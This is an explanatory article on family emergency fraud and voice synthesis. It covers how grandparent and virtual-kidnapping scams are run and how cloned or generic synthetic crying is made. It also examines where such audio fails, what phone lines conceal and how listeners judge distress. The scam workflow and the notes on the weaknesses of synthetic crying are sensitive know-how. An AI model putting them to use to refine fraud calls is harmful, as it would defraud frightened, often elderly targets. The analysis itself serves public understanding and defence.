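# Synthetic distress audio and voice cloning in family emergency fraud

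## Family emergency fraud before and after voice synthesis

In a family emergency scam, a caller claims that a relative of the target is in urgent trouble, usually a car crash, an arrest or an injury, and needs money. The target is the person who receives the call and is asked to pay. The imitated person is the relative whose voice or identity the caller uses, and who is normally safe, somewhere else and unaware of the scam. North American police and prosecutors use the term grandparent scam when the target is a grandparent, and the FBI also uses the term "distress" scam. In a virtual kidnapping, the caller falsely claims to hold a relative captive and demands a ransom, usually keeping the target on the phone until the money has been sent.

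Many of these calls open with distress audio, meaning crying, screaming or frightened speech that the caller performs or plays to the target. People used to supply this audio, live or recorded, but software can now generate it and copy a particular relative's voice. The rest of the fraud, from choosing a target to collecting the cash, developed before software could do this, and most of it still depends on people.

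### How a call runs

William Hayes, a Los Angeles police captain, said in the Los Angeles Times' *FBI, LAPD offer warning about kidnapping scam that targeted hundreds* (2017) that most virtual kidnappers chose an area code and dialled until somebody gave in, while others first studied a family on social media. In South Korea, callers have lately been ringing parents in districts full of private academies and opening with the names of the child and the academy, according to an alert from the country's financial regulator, the Financial Supervisory Service, reported by Bae (2026) in *Sob sob, Mom, a drunk person hit me*.

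The target then hears the distress audio, usually only a few words. A caller who does not know the relative's name can get it from the target. In a Texas case that ended in a conviction in 2018, victims heard a gasping voice call for "mom" or "dad" and often answered with their child's name, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Woman Sentenced in Virtual Kidnapping Extortion Scheme*. A Hong Kong interviewee in *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults* recalled a caller who kept repeating "uncle" and would not give a name. If the voice sounds wrong, the caller blames it on something like tears or a broken nose, according to the City of Albuquerque's *Grandparent Scams*.

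Soon a second speaker takes over. In a grandparent scam this is a supposed lawyer, police officer or court official; in a virtual kidnapping it is the kidnapper. Polizei NRW's *Cashing in by phone call* describes an office assistant at a German state police headquarters who woke at half past three in the morning to a young woman crying about a car accident she had caused. The assistant was sure it was her pregnant daughter. A few minutes later another woman came on the line and introduced herself as night staff at the Düsseldorf District Court. The handover helps the fraudster because it takes the imitated voice off the line before the target can ask it much, and replaces it with a stranger the target has no reason to recognise. In a New Jersey case that the U.S. Department of Justice brought in 2024, prosecutors quote a supposed relative telling the target to "just do whatever" the next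 man said at the bank.

A single call to the imitated person would end the fraud, so the fraudster has to prevent that call. East County Magazine's *THE GRANDPARENT SCAM* (2012) includes an FBI text in which a fake grandson begs his grandparent not to tell his parents, because they would only get upset. Callers from Montreal allegedly told older Americans that a "gag order" forbade them to mention the supposed arrest, according to the IRS's *Seven additional Canadian nationals charged in connection with nationwide multimillion-dollar “grandparent scam”* (2026). Virtual kidnappers keep the victim on the phone. Kushner's *We Have Your Daughter* (2022) follows a software engineer in Princeton who had to name each street as he drove to the bank. He declined repeated calls from his wife, who had meanwhile reached their daughter, safe at university.

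Caller ID spoofing sends a false number with a call, so a call centre abroad can seem to be ringing from the target's own country. The false number can also be a relative's, and if it is saved in the target's contacts, the screen shows the relative's name, as the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation warned in ThreatRoundup's *Your Relative’s Voice, Their Number, and a Fake Kidnapping* (2026).

Callers ask for money the target can get quickly. The Princeton father wired $4,000 to Mexico City. The Korean callers want about 500,000 won ($375), which a parent can transfer without using savings, and they want it before the call ends. Grandparents more often hand over cash at the door or mail it. The calls may continue after the victim pays. Prosecutors in Boston allege that one group called its victims back two or three more times with various pretexts, such as that a pregnant woman had lost her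 baby in the crash.

### Callers, couriers and launderers

The Boston case shows how the work is divided. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Thirteen Individuals Charged for Operating Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme*, from August 2025, describes call centres in the Dominican Republic staffed with English speakers. An "opener" played the grandchild, and a "closer" called later as the grandchild's attorney. Managers allegedly handed out scripts, paid the staff and kept a scoreboard of how much each person had brought in. In the United States, "runners" sent rideshare drivers to collect packages of cash from the victims' homes. The drivers did not know what they were carrying, and some drove victims to the bank for more. The runners deposited the money into accounts or passed it to accomplices, and launderers moved it to the Dominican Republic.

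Other networks vary the pattern slightly. In the New Jersey case, "dispatchers" recruited and managed the couriers, who gave false names and left fake receipts (Justice Department, *Sixteen Defendants Charged in Connection with Transnational "Grandparent Scam"*). The Montreal group allegedly sent a man posing as a bail bondsman, and some of its money reached Canada as cryptocurrency.

All of these details are allegations from charging documents. In outline, they match a concluded case in Kentucky, where the U.S. Attorney's Office (2025) announced a sentence of five years and one month for a Canadian, the last of six defendants. In that case too, callers in Canadian call centres convinced older people that a relative had been in an accident, couriers collected the cash at the door and others laundered it.

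In such an organisation, only the opener has to pass for somebody the target knows. Voice synthesis can do some or all of the opener's job. It doesn't help the closer, who can use any confident adult voice, and it can't replace the couriers, who are the most exposed members of these groups because they have to turn up in person.

### The fraud before voice synthesis

Japanese police were counting such calls more than twenty years ago. The Japan Times (2004) reported their figures for "ore ore" ("it's me") fraud, named after the opening words of callers posing as relatives. In 2003, the callers got money in 4,319 of 6,504 cases, about 4.3 billion yen in total. The newspaper described this as success in two out of three calls, but the true rate per call was surely lower, since people who hang up on a stranger seldom report it.

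The FBI's internet crime centre began to receive reports of the grandparent scam in 2008. Monash Lens' *Students targeted* (2018) traces fraud against Chinese and Taiwanese families to the late 1990s. By 2018 the syndicates were giving their members written instructions for disguising the calling number and winning trust with a few personal details. In the version that reached Australia that year, callers posing as Chinese embassy officials told students that they were under investigation and must hide for a few days without contacting anyone. The syndicate then rang the parents and demanded a ransom. This variant works without imitating the student's voice, because the parents try to reach their child, fail, and take the silence as proof of a kidnapping.

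The best-documented American cases are the virtual kidnappings that the FBI investigated from Los Angeles. Erik Arbuthnot, the agent in charge, told Kushner that when he first became interested in the fake kidnappings, colleagues advised him to work on real ones instead. Then, in the summer of 2015, a Beverly Hills detective reported a string of them. One mother there thought she heard her daughter, hysterical and out of breath, but could make out little beyond the words "van" and "kidnapped". By July 2017, the Los Angeles police had counted at least 250 calls to city residents, with losses of roughly $114,000, and the FBI believed there had been thousands nationwide.

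According to Arbuthnot, the callers had a young woman they knew act out a kidnapping, recorded her, and played the same generic recording to everyone who answered. He estimated that a hundred calls failed for each one that worked. After a mother near Houston left $25,000 in a playground bin, a camera recorded the number plate of the woman who collected it, Yanette Rodriguez Acosta. Investigators traced the calls to Acosta's boyfriend, who was serving a sentence for murder and kidnapping in a Mexico City prison and, as Arbuthnot pointed out, could spend all day making calls. Acosta pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 88 months in what the FBI described as the first federal prosecution for virtual kidnapping. At her sentencing, a mother testified that the screams and the caller's threats had made her legs give way, Courthouse News reported.

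A call to a Los Angeles police sergeant in 2015 suggests that the recordings were not very good. He heard a woman scream "Daddy, help me", and told the Los Angeles Times that he did not recognise the voice. The call still frightened him, and he did not believe his daughter was safe until other officers helped him confirm that she was at school. Kushner's retelling five years later describes the scream as his daughter's. A similar call in 2017, with screams and the words "We have your daughter", worked less well because the U.S. Forest Service employee who received it had no daughter, according to AARP, the American association for older people.

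### Who is vulnerable

Discussions of this fraud use the word "vulnerable" in two senses. Applied to the imitated person, it refers to the child, infant or grandchild whose supposed helplessness makes the target act. That helplessness is part of the caller's story, and the child may not exist. It also helps the caller because nobody expects a terrified seven-year-old to give clear answers. In grandparent scams, the imitated person is usually old enough to drive and to be in jail, so the helplessness comes from the situation and has little to do with age.

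Many vulnerable targets are older people. *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* cites an estimate that about one in eighteen cognitively intact older Americans falls victim to some kind of financial fraud each year. The average age of the victims in the Boston case was 84. But virtual kidnapping also catches middle-aged parents who show no sign of frailty. The Princeton father worked at Google and answered calls from unknown numbers so that he could report telemarketers to the authorities. Like an 84-year-old grandmother, he had somebody to be afraid for. The Chinese students in Australia were vulnerable in two ways, because the syndicate first deceived them and then used them to frighten their parents.

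### Three kinds of distress audio

Distress audio performed by a person, whether live or recorded, requires someone who can act and speaks the target's language. A recording costs almost nothing to reuse, which made blind dialling worthwhile for men in prison. However, a recording of a young woman screaming can only pass for a daughter, as the Forest Service call showed, and it cannot answer questions. A live opener can answer them, but this requires staff and training, and the performer's voice may not suit the role.

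A generic synthetic voice imitates a type of speaker, such as a small child, rather than a particular person. A fraudster with software that can produce convincing distress needs no actor and no sample of anyone's voice, and can choose the voice's sex, approximate age and words to suit the story. Much of the effect may come from nonverbal vocalisations, which are wordless vocal sounds such as a sob, a scream or an infant's cry. The Korean regulator says parents fall for the crying because it is indistinct and differs little from one child to the next. If the regulator is right, a well-made sob that imitates no particular child may work nearly as well as a copy of the real child's. The regulator's alert attributed the crying to AI, but Bae's report leaves open whether the callers had copied individual children.

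A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a specific real person. Making one requires a sample of that person's voice, and the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, warns that a short clip from something posted online is enough. The caller also needs to know which parent or grandparent to ring. With a clone, the target can listen for longer, and to calmer speech, and still recognize the voice, so the caller doesn't need an excuse for sounding different, such as a broken nose. Arshad (2026) reported one such case in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*.

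However, voice cloning fits poorly with the old economics of the fraud. Arbuthnot's callers could tolerate a hundred failures because they reused the same recording, whereas a clone of one woman's daughter is useful against almost no one outside that family. Callers who clone a voice have to do research first, and would presumably want more than a few hundred dollars for it. That research may be getting easier. Teresa Murray of the U.S. Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, says AI now helps scammers search leaked data and public posts to find out who is related to whom.

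Voice conversion fits more than one of these categories. It makes recorded or live speech sound like another speaker, or convey another emotion, without changing the words. A human opener could use it to keep talking and answering questions in a child's voice, either generic or cloned.

The target usually cannot tell which kind of audio they heard, even when the voice sounded very much like their relative's. The woman in the U.S. Postal Inspection Service's *Grandparent Scam PSA* (2019) said that her caller "sounded exactly like him". The postal inspector who presented her case attributed this to a few facts the scammer had gathered about the family and an invented accident.

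## How distressed and child-like voices are synthesised

A voice-cloning system needs its user to supply a short recording of the person to imitate and the words to speak. The recording can be short because the system's model has already been trained on the speech of many other people. Because the model relies on that training, the results are worse for crying, small children's voices and other sounds that are rare in the training recordings.

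### From a short recording to new speech

Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, describe the usual sequence. A speaker encoder first turns the reference recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises how the voice sounds. Engineers train the encoder to tell speakers apart, so two recordings of one person should produce similar lists. An acoustic model then uses the embedding and the text to generate a compact description of the new speech. In many systems this description is a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. In many newer ones it is a string of codec tokens, each of which stands for a very short piece of sound in a catalogue that the software has learned. Finally, a decoder, often called a vocoder, turns the description into an audio waveform.

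Earlier neural systems needed retraining for each new voice, which took more audio and a lot of computing. With embeddings, the same model can produce a new voice from a different list of numbers. Some recent systems use the tokens of the reference recording directly, and the model generates new speech as a continuation of that recording in the same voice.

A model that generates codec tokens one after another learns this conditional probability:

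$$p_\theta(a \mid x, s) = \prod_{i=1}^{T} p_\theta(a_i \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1}, x, s)$$

Here $a$ is the whole sequence of audio tokens, $a_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $T$ is the number of tokens. The text is $x$, and the speaker is $s$, given either as an embedding or as the tokens of the reference recording. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, which training adjusts to make the real recordings in the training collection as probable as possible. The vertical bar means "given", and the large $\prod$ multiplies the probabilities of the individual tokens. The formula gives the probability of a stretch of sound for these words in this voice, with each token also depending on the tokens before it. To produce speech, the system draws tokens according to these probabilities, so the same text and voice can sound slightly different each time. Diffusion models instead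 start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the same information about text and speaker.

The person in the sample need not have spoken the words or sounded afraid. If the sample is calm and the user wants panic, the model has to derive the panic from other speakers.

Voice synthesis gives very good results for ordinary speech, but measurements of synthetic crying are less favourable. In a 2025 experiment by Barrington and colleagues, cited by Sun and colleagues, listeners took a commercial system's clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Biometric Update reported in September 2025 that Nadine Lavan, a psychologist at Queen Mary University of London who co-led another study, said naturalistic, human-sounding AI speech had now arrived. A contributor to Fortune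 (2025) wrote that a few seconds of audio are now enough to make a convincing clone, complete with emotion and breathing noise.

### The three-second claim

Many warnings about this fraud state that three seconds of audio give an "85% match". The figure comes from *Beware the Artificial Impostor* (2023), by the security company McAfee. The company's researchers gave a free tool three to four seconds of a colleague's speech and got what they considered a convincing clone, at an "estimated" 85% match. McAfee's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Voice Scams on the Rise*, listed as its first point beneath the headline that "just three seconds" were enough.

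The percentage is a judgement by McAfee's own staff, not the share of listeners the clone would fool. They considered how alike the voices were and whether the clone had a natural pace, breathing sounds and the occasional stutter. They classed a likeness below 60% as low, 60 to 85% as medium, and 85% or more as high, so a clone at 85% is on the boundary between medium and high. McAfee gives no formula for the percentage and reports no listening test with outsiders, including the colleague's family. Nor does it report testing the clone over a phone line or making it cry.

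These details disappeared as the claim spread. Xavier (2025), in *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust*, put the claim directly after Barrington's results and introduced it as "another experiment", which makes an in-house estimate look like a comparable scientific finding. Entrepreneur reported the match as "85% accuracy". In April 2026 another security company, Trend Micro, repeated the three-second figure in *AI Voice Cloning* (2026).

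The three-second figure is believable, since Sun and colleagues also describe systems that need only seconds of speech. They add that short or noisy samples make the clone worse, and that background sound can carry over into it. McAfee's researchers found that distinctive voices were harder to copy and that some tools struggled to convey the emotion of a sentence. The finding about emotion is more relevant to family emergency fraud than the 85% figure.

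### Why calm speech is a poor guide to crying

One person's voice varies a great deal. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that emotion alters pitch, loudness, timing and voice quality, and that stress affects many of the same properties. In an aviation simulator study it cites, a heavier mental load raised speakers' average pitch and loudness but narrowed their pitch range.

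An embedding made from a birthday video therefore describes how the person sounded at the party. Sun and colleagues list weak capture of emotion as a known limitation of embeddings. They also note that models trained to minimise their average error drift towards the population average and lose what is distinctive about one speaker. A system that has to produce a sob from calm speech will thus tend to produce a typical sob with some of the target speaker's timbre, and any resemblance to that person's own crying is largely due to chance.

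The mismatch is probably smallest for a shaky sentence or a frightened whisper, which are still speech. It should be largest for gulps of air, cracks in the voice and hoarse screams, because a calm recording contains nothing like them. Age can also widen it. Puberty changes the pitch of the voice and the size of the vocal tract, so a video of a boy at eleven is a poor basis for imitating him at fifteen. However, parents may not have heard an adult son or daughter sob for many years, which helps the fraudster because they have little to compare the clone with.

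Emotional voice conversion can start from a calm recording. The software separates what the person said from how they said it, and applies patterns of pitch, loudness and timing learned from emotional speech. Recordings of emotional speech are scarce, according to Sun and colleagues, and systems have to balance expressiveness against intelligibility.

Nallaguntla, Kshirsagar and Avila (2026), in *Phoneme-Level Deepfake Detection Across Emotional Conditions Using Self-Supervised Embeddings*, compared synthetic emotional speech with real emotional speech. They took 5,600 utterances that two systems had converted from neutral speech into angry, happy, sad or surprised speech, along with recordings of the same two speakers really expressing those emotions in the same sentences. They split the recordings into individual speech sounds and trained software to tell real from converted. For sad speech,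 the software was right between 73% and 94% of the time, depending on the vowel and the system, compared with about 50% for guessing. The converted speech differed most from the real in complex vowels, such as those in "law" and "now", and in consonants such as "sh" and "ch".

Both conversion systems are several years old, and newer ones may do better. More importantly, a sentence spoken in a sad voice is very different from crying. The results show where conversion tends to go wrong, but not whether a current system could turn a cheerful voice message into a convincing plea for help.

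### Sobs and screams

A sob has no standard spelling, and a model trained only on recordings of people reading aloud would have had very few examples of one. Current systems let users put a label in the text where the sound should come, or describe the performance in words. *NVV-SuperBench* (Xue, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of these systems on 45 kinds of nonverbal vocalisation, including five forms of crying (crying, crying loudly, sobbing, wailing and whimpering). A panel of 97 people scored each sound from 1 to 5 for how natural and effective it was, or 0 if it was missing or almost inaudible.

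Good speech did not guarantee good nonverbal sounds. The best English system that worked from descriptions scored 4.07 for the naturalness of its speech but only 2.68 for its nonverbal sounds. The best system that worked from labels scored 4.60 and 3.92, though it offered only about a quarter of the 45 sounds. Laughs, coughs and gasps generally came out well. The forms of crying and faint mouth noises such as lip smacks were among the hardest. Only two of the eight label-based systems had a label for any kind of crying, and one of those averaged 0.10 for its nonverbal sounds in Chinese, meaning listeners usually heard none.

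The researchers attribute the trouble with crying largely to its length. Unlike a cough, sobbing has to build up and die away over several seconds while still sounding like the same person.

Training data are another obstacle. *NonverbalTTS* (Borisov, Spirin and Diatlova, 2025) presents an English collection that consists mostly of breathing and laughter and has no category for crying. *Toward Natural Emotional Text-To-Speech System with Fine-Grained Non-Verbal Expression Control* (2026), however, uses a selection of nonverbal sounds by 60 women, including crying and screaming. People who cry for a speech collection are presumably acting, so a model trained on their recordings learns acted crying. That may be good enough for a phone scam, since the people who open these calls are also acting.

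Newer systems have not clearly solved the problem. *The NVVSpeech Challenge 2026* (Xue, Cao and colleagues, 2026), published in October, describes a competition covering 16 kinds of sound in Chinese and English, including crying. An AI judge gave the best system 75.8 points out of 100, less than two points above the organisers' baseline. When human listeners' judgements carried most of the weight, first place went to an entry that the AI judge had scored below the baseline. These scores pool all 16 sounds, so a system could do well overall and still synthesise crying badly.

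Neither evaluation included screams. A scream is shorter than a bout of sobbing and probably reveals less about who is screaming, so a fraudster may gain little by generating one. The callers in the Mexico City prison used a recording instead.

### Children and infants

Children sound different from adults partly because their vocal folds are shorter and vibrate faster. A man's voice typically has a pitch of a little over 100 hertz (vibrations per second), a woman's is around 200, and a young child's is often 250 to 300. Children also have a shorter vocal tract, the passage from the vocal folds to the lips. This raises its resonances, which are the frequencies that the tract amplifies and that give each vowel its character. For a neutral vowel, a plain tube with one closed end is a fair approximation:

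$$F_n = \frac{(2n-1)\,c}{4L}$$

$F_n$ is the frequency of the $n$th resonance, $c$ is the speed of sound in the tract (about 350 metres per second) and $L$ is the length of the tract. For a man with a 17.5-centimetre tract, the first three resonances are at 500, 1,500 and 2,500 hertz. For a young child with a tract of about 12 centimetres, they are at roughly 730, 2,190 and 3,650 hertz.

Pitch and resonances change at different rates as a child grows. Speeding up a recording of an adult raises both by the same factor, which is one reason the result sounds like a cartoon character. Small children also pause in odd places, mispronounce words and build sentences differently. A model can learn these habits, but only from recordings of children.

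Such recordings are scarce because researchers need the parents' consent and the youngest children cannot read a script. A good collection also needs many speakers of every age, since five-year-olds sound very different from ten-year-olds. Sun and colleagues mention a speech model trained on more than 100,000 hours of speech, presumably almost all of it from adults. They also report that clones are less reliable for accents that are rare in the training data. The same probably applies to children's voices, in which case a clone of a six-year-old would tend to sound too old.

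A generic child's voice avoids part of this difficulty because it does not have to match a particular person's. Such voices are already on sale. In letters published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Maggie Hassan asked one voice company how it prevents misuse of the synthetic "adolescent" voices that users can design and the child-like voices in its library. The company's terms prohibit cloning a real minor's voice.

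A model that generates an infant's cry needs no text, only the kind of cry to produce. Much of the interest in generating cries comes from engineers who build cry classifiers, programs meant to distinguish hunger from pain or detect signs of illness. They have few labelled recordings, so some generate artificial cries to add to their training data. They judge these cries by whether the classifier improves, and it may well improve even if the cries would sound wrong to a parent. Their success is therefore weak evidence that anyone can fake a baby convincingly over the phone. A fraudster would hardly need to, since recordings of real babies crying are easy to find.

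### Live voice conversion

Text-to-speech voice cloning is awkward in a phone conversation. *Realtime AI-Supported Voice Conversion (Deepfake) and its applications on Vishing*, a study by Alobera, López and Lasa that the security company NCC Group published in September 2025, describes two unsatisfactory options. The caller can play sentences prepared in advance, which may not fit what the target asks, or type each reply while the target waits.

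In live voice conversion, the caller talks and the software processes the speech in short slices. It separates the words and pitch from the caller's vocal identity, substitutes the vocal identity of the imitated person and rebuilds the sound. The delay is therefore at least the length of a slice plus its processing time, and the phone network adds its own. If a second of speech takes longer than a second to process, the software falls further behind as the caller talks.

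The NCC team took recordings of senior staff from public sources such as company blogs and social media. They mention five minutes of speech as the minimum, and they needed a few hours to train a model of one voice. An ordinary laptop with a modest graphics processor was enough for a working demonstration. They say many individuals could afford the cost but give no price. They also don't give the delay in milliseconds, writing only that it would be unreasonable to expect the people they called to notice the deception.

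NCC Group reports that its callers obtained password resets and email address changes in authorised exercises against real organisations. The company sells such tests and benefits if clients take the danger seriously.

A family emergency call would be harder to fake in some respects. Senior executives give talks and interviews, whereas a schoolchild may not have five minutes of clean speech online. The NCC callers could also sound businesslike, while a caller posing as a frightened daughter has to sound terrified. Voice conversion can preserve the caller's pitch and timing, so poor acting will still be audible in the daughter's voice, though a skilled actor could add the panic that the calm training recordings lack. Sobs may still convert poorly, because they contain no words to preserve and the model was trained on ordinary speech. The NCC team reports no attempt at crying.

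### What the phone line hides

A traditional phone call carries only frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz, although many mobile and internet calls now reach about 7,000. The target cannot hear a clone's flaws above the call's upper limit. Nallaguntla and colleagues found large deviations in "sh" and "ch", and part of the energy of these sounds lies above that limit. The call removes less of the error in the complex vowels, because most of what distinguishes them falls within its range. For the child with the 12-centimetre tract, the third resonance lies just above the limit of a traditional call, so a listener has less information for judging whether the voice is right.

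Compression makes real voices sound less natural. Mobile networks save capacity by encoding sound in ways designed mainly for normal speech, which can degrade screams and sobs. A small loudspeaker may also distort loud sounds. A real daughter screaming down a bad line could sound metallic or broken, so the target has an innocent explanation for the flaws in a fake voice. Sun and colleagues point out that the same losses make artefacts harder for detection software to find. But a phone line cannot disguise poor timing or wording, such as a sob that breaks off too abruptly or a six-year-old who speaks in formal adult language.

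## How listeners respond to distress and whether they can recognise a fake

Distress audio has to alarm the target and pass for a particular relative. Alarming people is easier, because screams and infant cries affect even listeners who don't know the person making them. Recognising somebody from such sounds is hard, and people are poor at telling synthetic speech from real speech. Researchers have mostly studied these abilities separately, using strangers' voices and listeners with nothing at stake, so applying their results to a family emergency call takes some guesswork.

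### What makes a scream alarming

People usually describe screams as loud and high-pitched, but many other sounds are too. In 2015 the neuroscientists Luc Arnal, David Poeppel and colleagues identified another property of screams, roughness, which is very fast variation in loudness or pitch. Normal speech varies four or five times a second, about once per syllable, while a scream varies 30 to 150 times a second, according to the Max Planck Society's *Scream if you have to*. Over most of that range, the changes are too fast for the ear to follow individually but too slow to merge into a steady note, so the scream sounds harsh.

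Inside Science's *Why Screams Are Rough On The Brain* (2015) describes a study in which researchers recorded 19 volunteers screaming, screaming sentences, speaking normally and making meaningless sounds such as "ahhh". Only the screams and screamed sentences were rough. Other volunteers found rougher sounds more alarming, whether the sounds came from voices, buzzers or alarms. Screams and alarms also increased activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. Listeners could tell more quickly and accurately whether a sound came from their left or right if it was rough, even when it was an ordinary vocal sound that the researchers had roughened artificially. Roughness itself therefore seems to affect listeners, even when nobody is really screaming.

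*Rough is salient* (Arnal and Gonçalves, 2025) describes a later experiment in which volunteers rated how unpleasant they found trains of clicks, at rates from 10 to 250 clicks a second. Dislike peaked at 40 clicks a second, even though faster trains contain more sound. It rose steadily with the rate only above about 130, where the clicks fuse into a tone.

A phone line should transmit much of this roughness. A pure tone whose loudness varies regularly has the form

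$$s(t) = \left[1 + m\sin(2\pi f_m t)\right]\sin(2\pi f_c t)$$

where $t$ is time, $f_c$ is the frequency of the tone, $f_m$ is the number of times a second that its loudness rises and falls, and $m$, between 0 and 1, is the depth of that variation. Multiplying this out gives three steady tones, at $f_c - f_m$, $f_c$ and $f_c + f_m$. A 1,000-hertz tone that pulses 40 times a second thus consists of tones at 960, 1,000 and 1,040 hertz, all well inside the 300 to 3,400 hertz of a traditional call. The line would remove a 40-hertz tone, but the roughness of a scream is a variation in much higher sounds. Compression may still smear it.

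*Neurocognitive processing efficiency for discriminating human non-alarm rather than alarm scream calls* sorts human screams into six types, some of them positive, and reports that listeners are more efficient at telling the non-alarm types apart. In *The emotional canvas of human screams*, Engelberg, Schwartz and Gouzoules (2021) had listeners rate 30 screams for six emotions. Different screams suggested different emotions, and length and roughness helped to separate anger and pain from surprise and happiness. A fraudster therefore cannot rely on just any scream to suggest a kidnapping, but the caller usually makes the intended meaning clear in the next sentence.

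### How adults respond to infant cries

Infants' cries are higher in pitch than small children's speech. *The Effects of Intranasal Oxytocin Administration on Sensitive Caregiving* describes an experiment that used a recorded cry that peaked at about 515 hertz and two copies that the researchers digitally raised to about 715 and 896 hertz. Listeners generally hear higher cries as more urgent.

However, pain can make a baby's cry unstable, like a scream, without raising its average pitch. For *Pain cues override identity cues in baby cries*, Corvin, Fauchon and colleagues (2024) recorded 22 two-month-old babies at home, while their parents bathed or dressed them, and again during a vaccination. The average pitch of the discomfort cries at home did not differ significantly from that of the pain cries during vaccination. But the discomfort cries stayed fairly close to 330 hertz, whereas the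 pain cries ranged from about 250 to 580 hertz, varied more in loudness and contained more noise.

Adults react quickly to cries. *Evidence for a Caregiving Instinct* reports that the brains of adults without children responded differently to infant and adult cries within 100 to 200 milliseconds, in regions involved in hearing, emotion and movement. In *Sex-Specific Automatic Responses to Infant Cries*, researchers used magnetic pulses to test how readily the motor cortex triggers movement. Infant cries increased this readiness, especially in women. The effect was weaker when the researchers raised the pitch of the cries, so a higher pitch does not strengthen every reaction.

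Hearing an infant cry also affects heart rate. *A Scientometric Review of Infant Cry and Caregiver Responsiveness* reports that mothers' heart rates slow and then quickly speed up when they hear their own infant cry, while fathers' only slow down. Earlier work cited in *Motion and emotion* found that hearing a distressed infant improved adults' performance of movements that needed effort and coordination. These findings are consistent with the body preparing to help. But the experiments did not measure whether people became more gullible, and a faster heart rate is weak evidence that someone will send money to a stranger.

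A parent who hears crying on the phone can tell that something is wrong but has to rely on the caller to explain what. In *Decoding of Baby Calls* (Lindová, Špinka and Nováková, 2015), 333 adults heard recordings of 19 infants and were almost perfect at telling negative situations, such as pain or isolation, from positive ones, such as play. But in *Infant cries convey both stable and dynamic information about age and identity*, 146 adults became familiar with one baby's cries and then tried to say whether new ones came from hunger, isolation or discomfort. They were right 34.8% of the time, no better than guessing, and parents did no better than other people.

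### Recognising someone from a scream or a cry

Engelberg, Schwartz and Gouzoules (2019), in *Do human screams permit individual recognition?*, tested whether listeners can tell who is screaming. They played 104 volunteers, nearly all students, pairs of screams taken mostly from films, television and sound libraries, and asked whether each pair came from one person or two. The volunteers were right for 76% of the pairs from one person and 71% of the pairs from two. These figures exclude some easier pairs in which the second scream was a stretched or shortened copy of the first.

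The researchers also calculated a measure that allows for a listener's tendency to favour one answer:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the proportion of one-person pairs that the listener called "same", and $F$ is the proportion of two-person pairs that the listener wrongly called "same". The function $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A listener who cannot tell the two kinds of pair apart scores 0, however often they say "same". The volunteers averaged 1.40, compared with 3.5 for listeners in an earlier experiment that used a single, calmly spoken vowel ("eh"). Screams therefore carry some information about identity, but a good deal less than the vowel does.

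The task was also easier than a parent's in at least one respect, because the volunteers compared two screams heard two seconds apart, whereas a parent has to compare one scream with a memory, probably of ordinary speech. Actors had supplied both screams in 47 of the 58 pairs, and one actor's screams may resemble each other more than one frightened person's do. Similarly, Engelberg and colleagues note that listeners are worse at telling people apart by spontaneous laughter than by deliberate laughter, though they do better if they know the person. Knowing a daughter's voice may also help her parents recognise her screams, but the experiment did not test this.

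There is more direct evidence in babies that distress hides identity. Corvin and colleagues trained software to recognise 18 babies. Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. When the software was trained and tested on discomfort cries, it gave the correct baby an average probability of 42%. This fell to 14.4% when it was tested on pain cries instead. Training it on pain cries did not help (13.6%), so the pain cries themselves differed less from baby to baby, and the drop was not just due to each baby having a different "signature" for pain. Corvin and colleagues suggest that this may have an evolutionary advantage, since a less distinctive cry may bring help from any adult nearby.

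They then familiarised each of 100 adults with one baby's discomfort cries and played them pain cries. The adults recognised their assigned baby 48.5% of the time and mistook another baby for it 30.8% of the time. Parents would probably do better, since they can distinguish their own infant's cries from others'. But a parent who knows a child's everyday voice well may know much less about how that child sounds in pain. Many family emergency calls open with an older child or adult sobbing, and none of these experiments used such sobs.

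### How much the voice has to prove

If cries reveal so little about identity, a short cry, the right name and a worried parent might be enough without an accurate clone. A method from forensic voice comparison helps to test this argument. As Yang and colleagues explain, the examiner should ask how much more probable a recording is if the suspect made it than if somebody else did. For a parent on the phone, the corresponding calculation is

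$$\frac{P(C \mid e)}{P(S \mid e)} = \frac{P(e \mid C)}{P(e \mid S)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(S)}$$

$C$ means that the crying comes from the parent's child, $S$ means that it comes from a stranger or a machine, and $e$ is the parent's impression of the voice. The last fraction is the odds of $C$ before the parent considers the voice. The fraction before it measures how strongly the voice should change those odds.

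In the baby experiment, listeners recognised the right baby 48.5% of the time and wrongly recognised another 30.8% of the time, so a sense of recognition multiplies the odds that the cry is the right baby's by about 1.6. A failure to recognise the cry multiplies them by about 0.74, which is 51.5% divided by 69.2%. A listener who started at even odds would be 61% sure it was the right baby after recognising the cry and 43% sure after failing to. A parent's impression should be more reliable than that of an adult who heard the baby only in an experiment. But if crying hides identity in older children too, failing to recognise the voice is only weak evidence of fraud. This may be why the Los Angeles police sergeant who did not recognise the screaming woman still feared for his daughter.

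Whether the parent believes the caller then depends mostly on the rest of the call and on what the parent already knows. A father is more likely to believe his daughter is in danger if she is driving home in the rain than if she is upstairs. Hearing the right name or seeing a familiar number on the screen also makes the call more believable. A parent may pay without being convinced. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a child is in danger, the $375 that callers demand in South Korea may seem worth paying.

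Some experimental evidence suggests that context affects how people judge voices. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026), listeners were asked to tell real newsreaders from clones. Some chose "fake" because the news sounded implausible, although the real and cloned versions used the same words. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), some listeners decided that a voice was synthetic because they assumed that banks use automated callers. A similar habit could help the fraudster in a family emergency call, because people would expect a grandson who has crashed his car to be crying.

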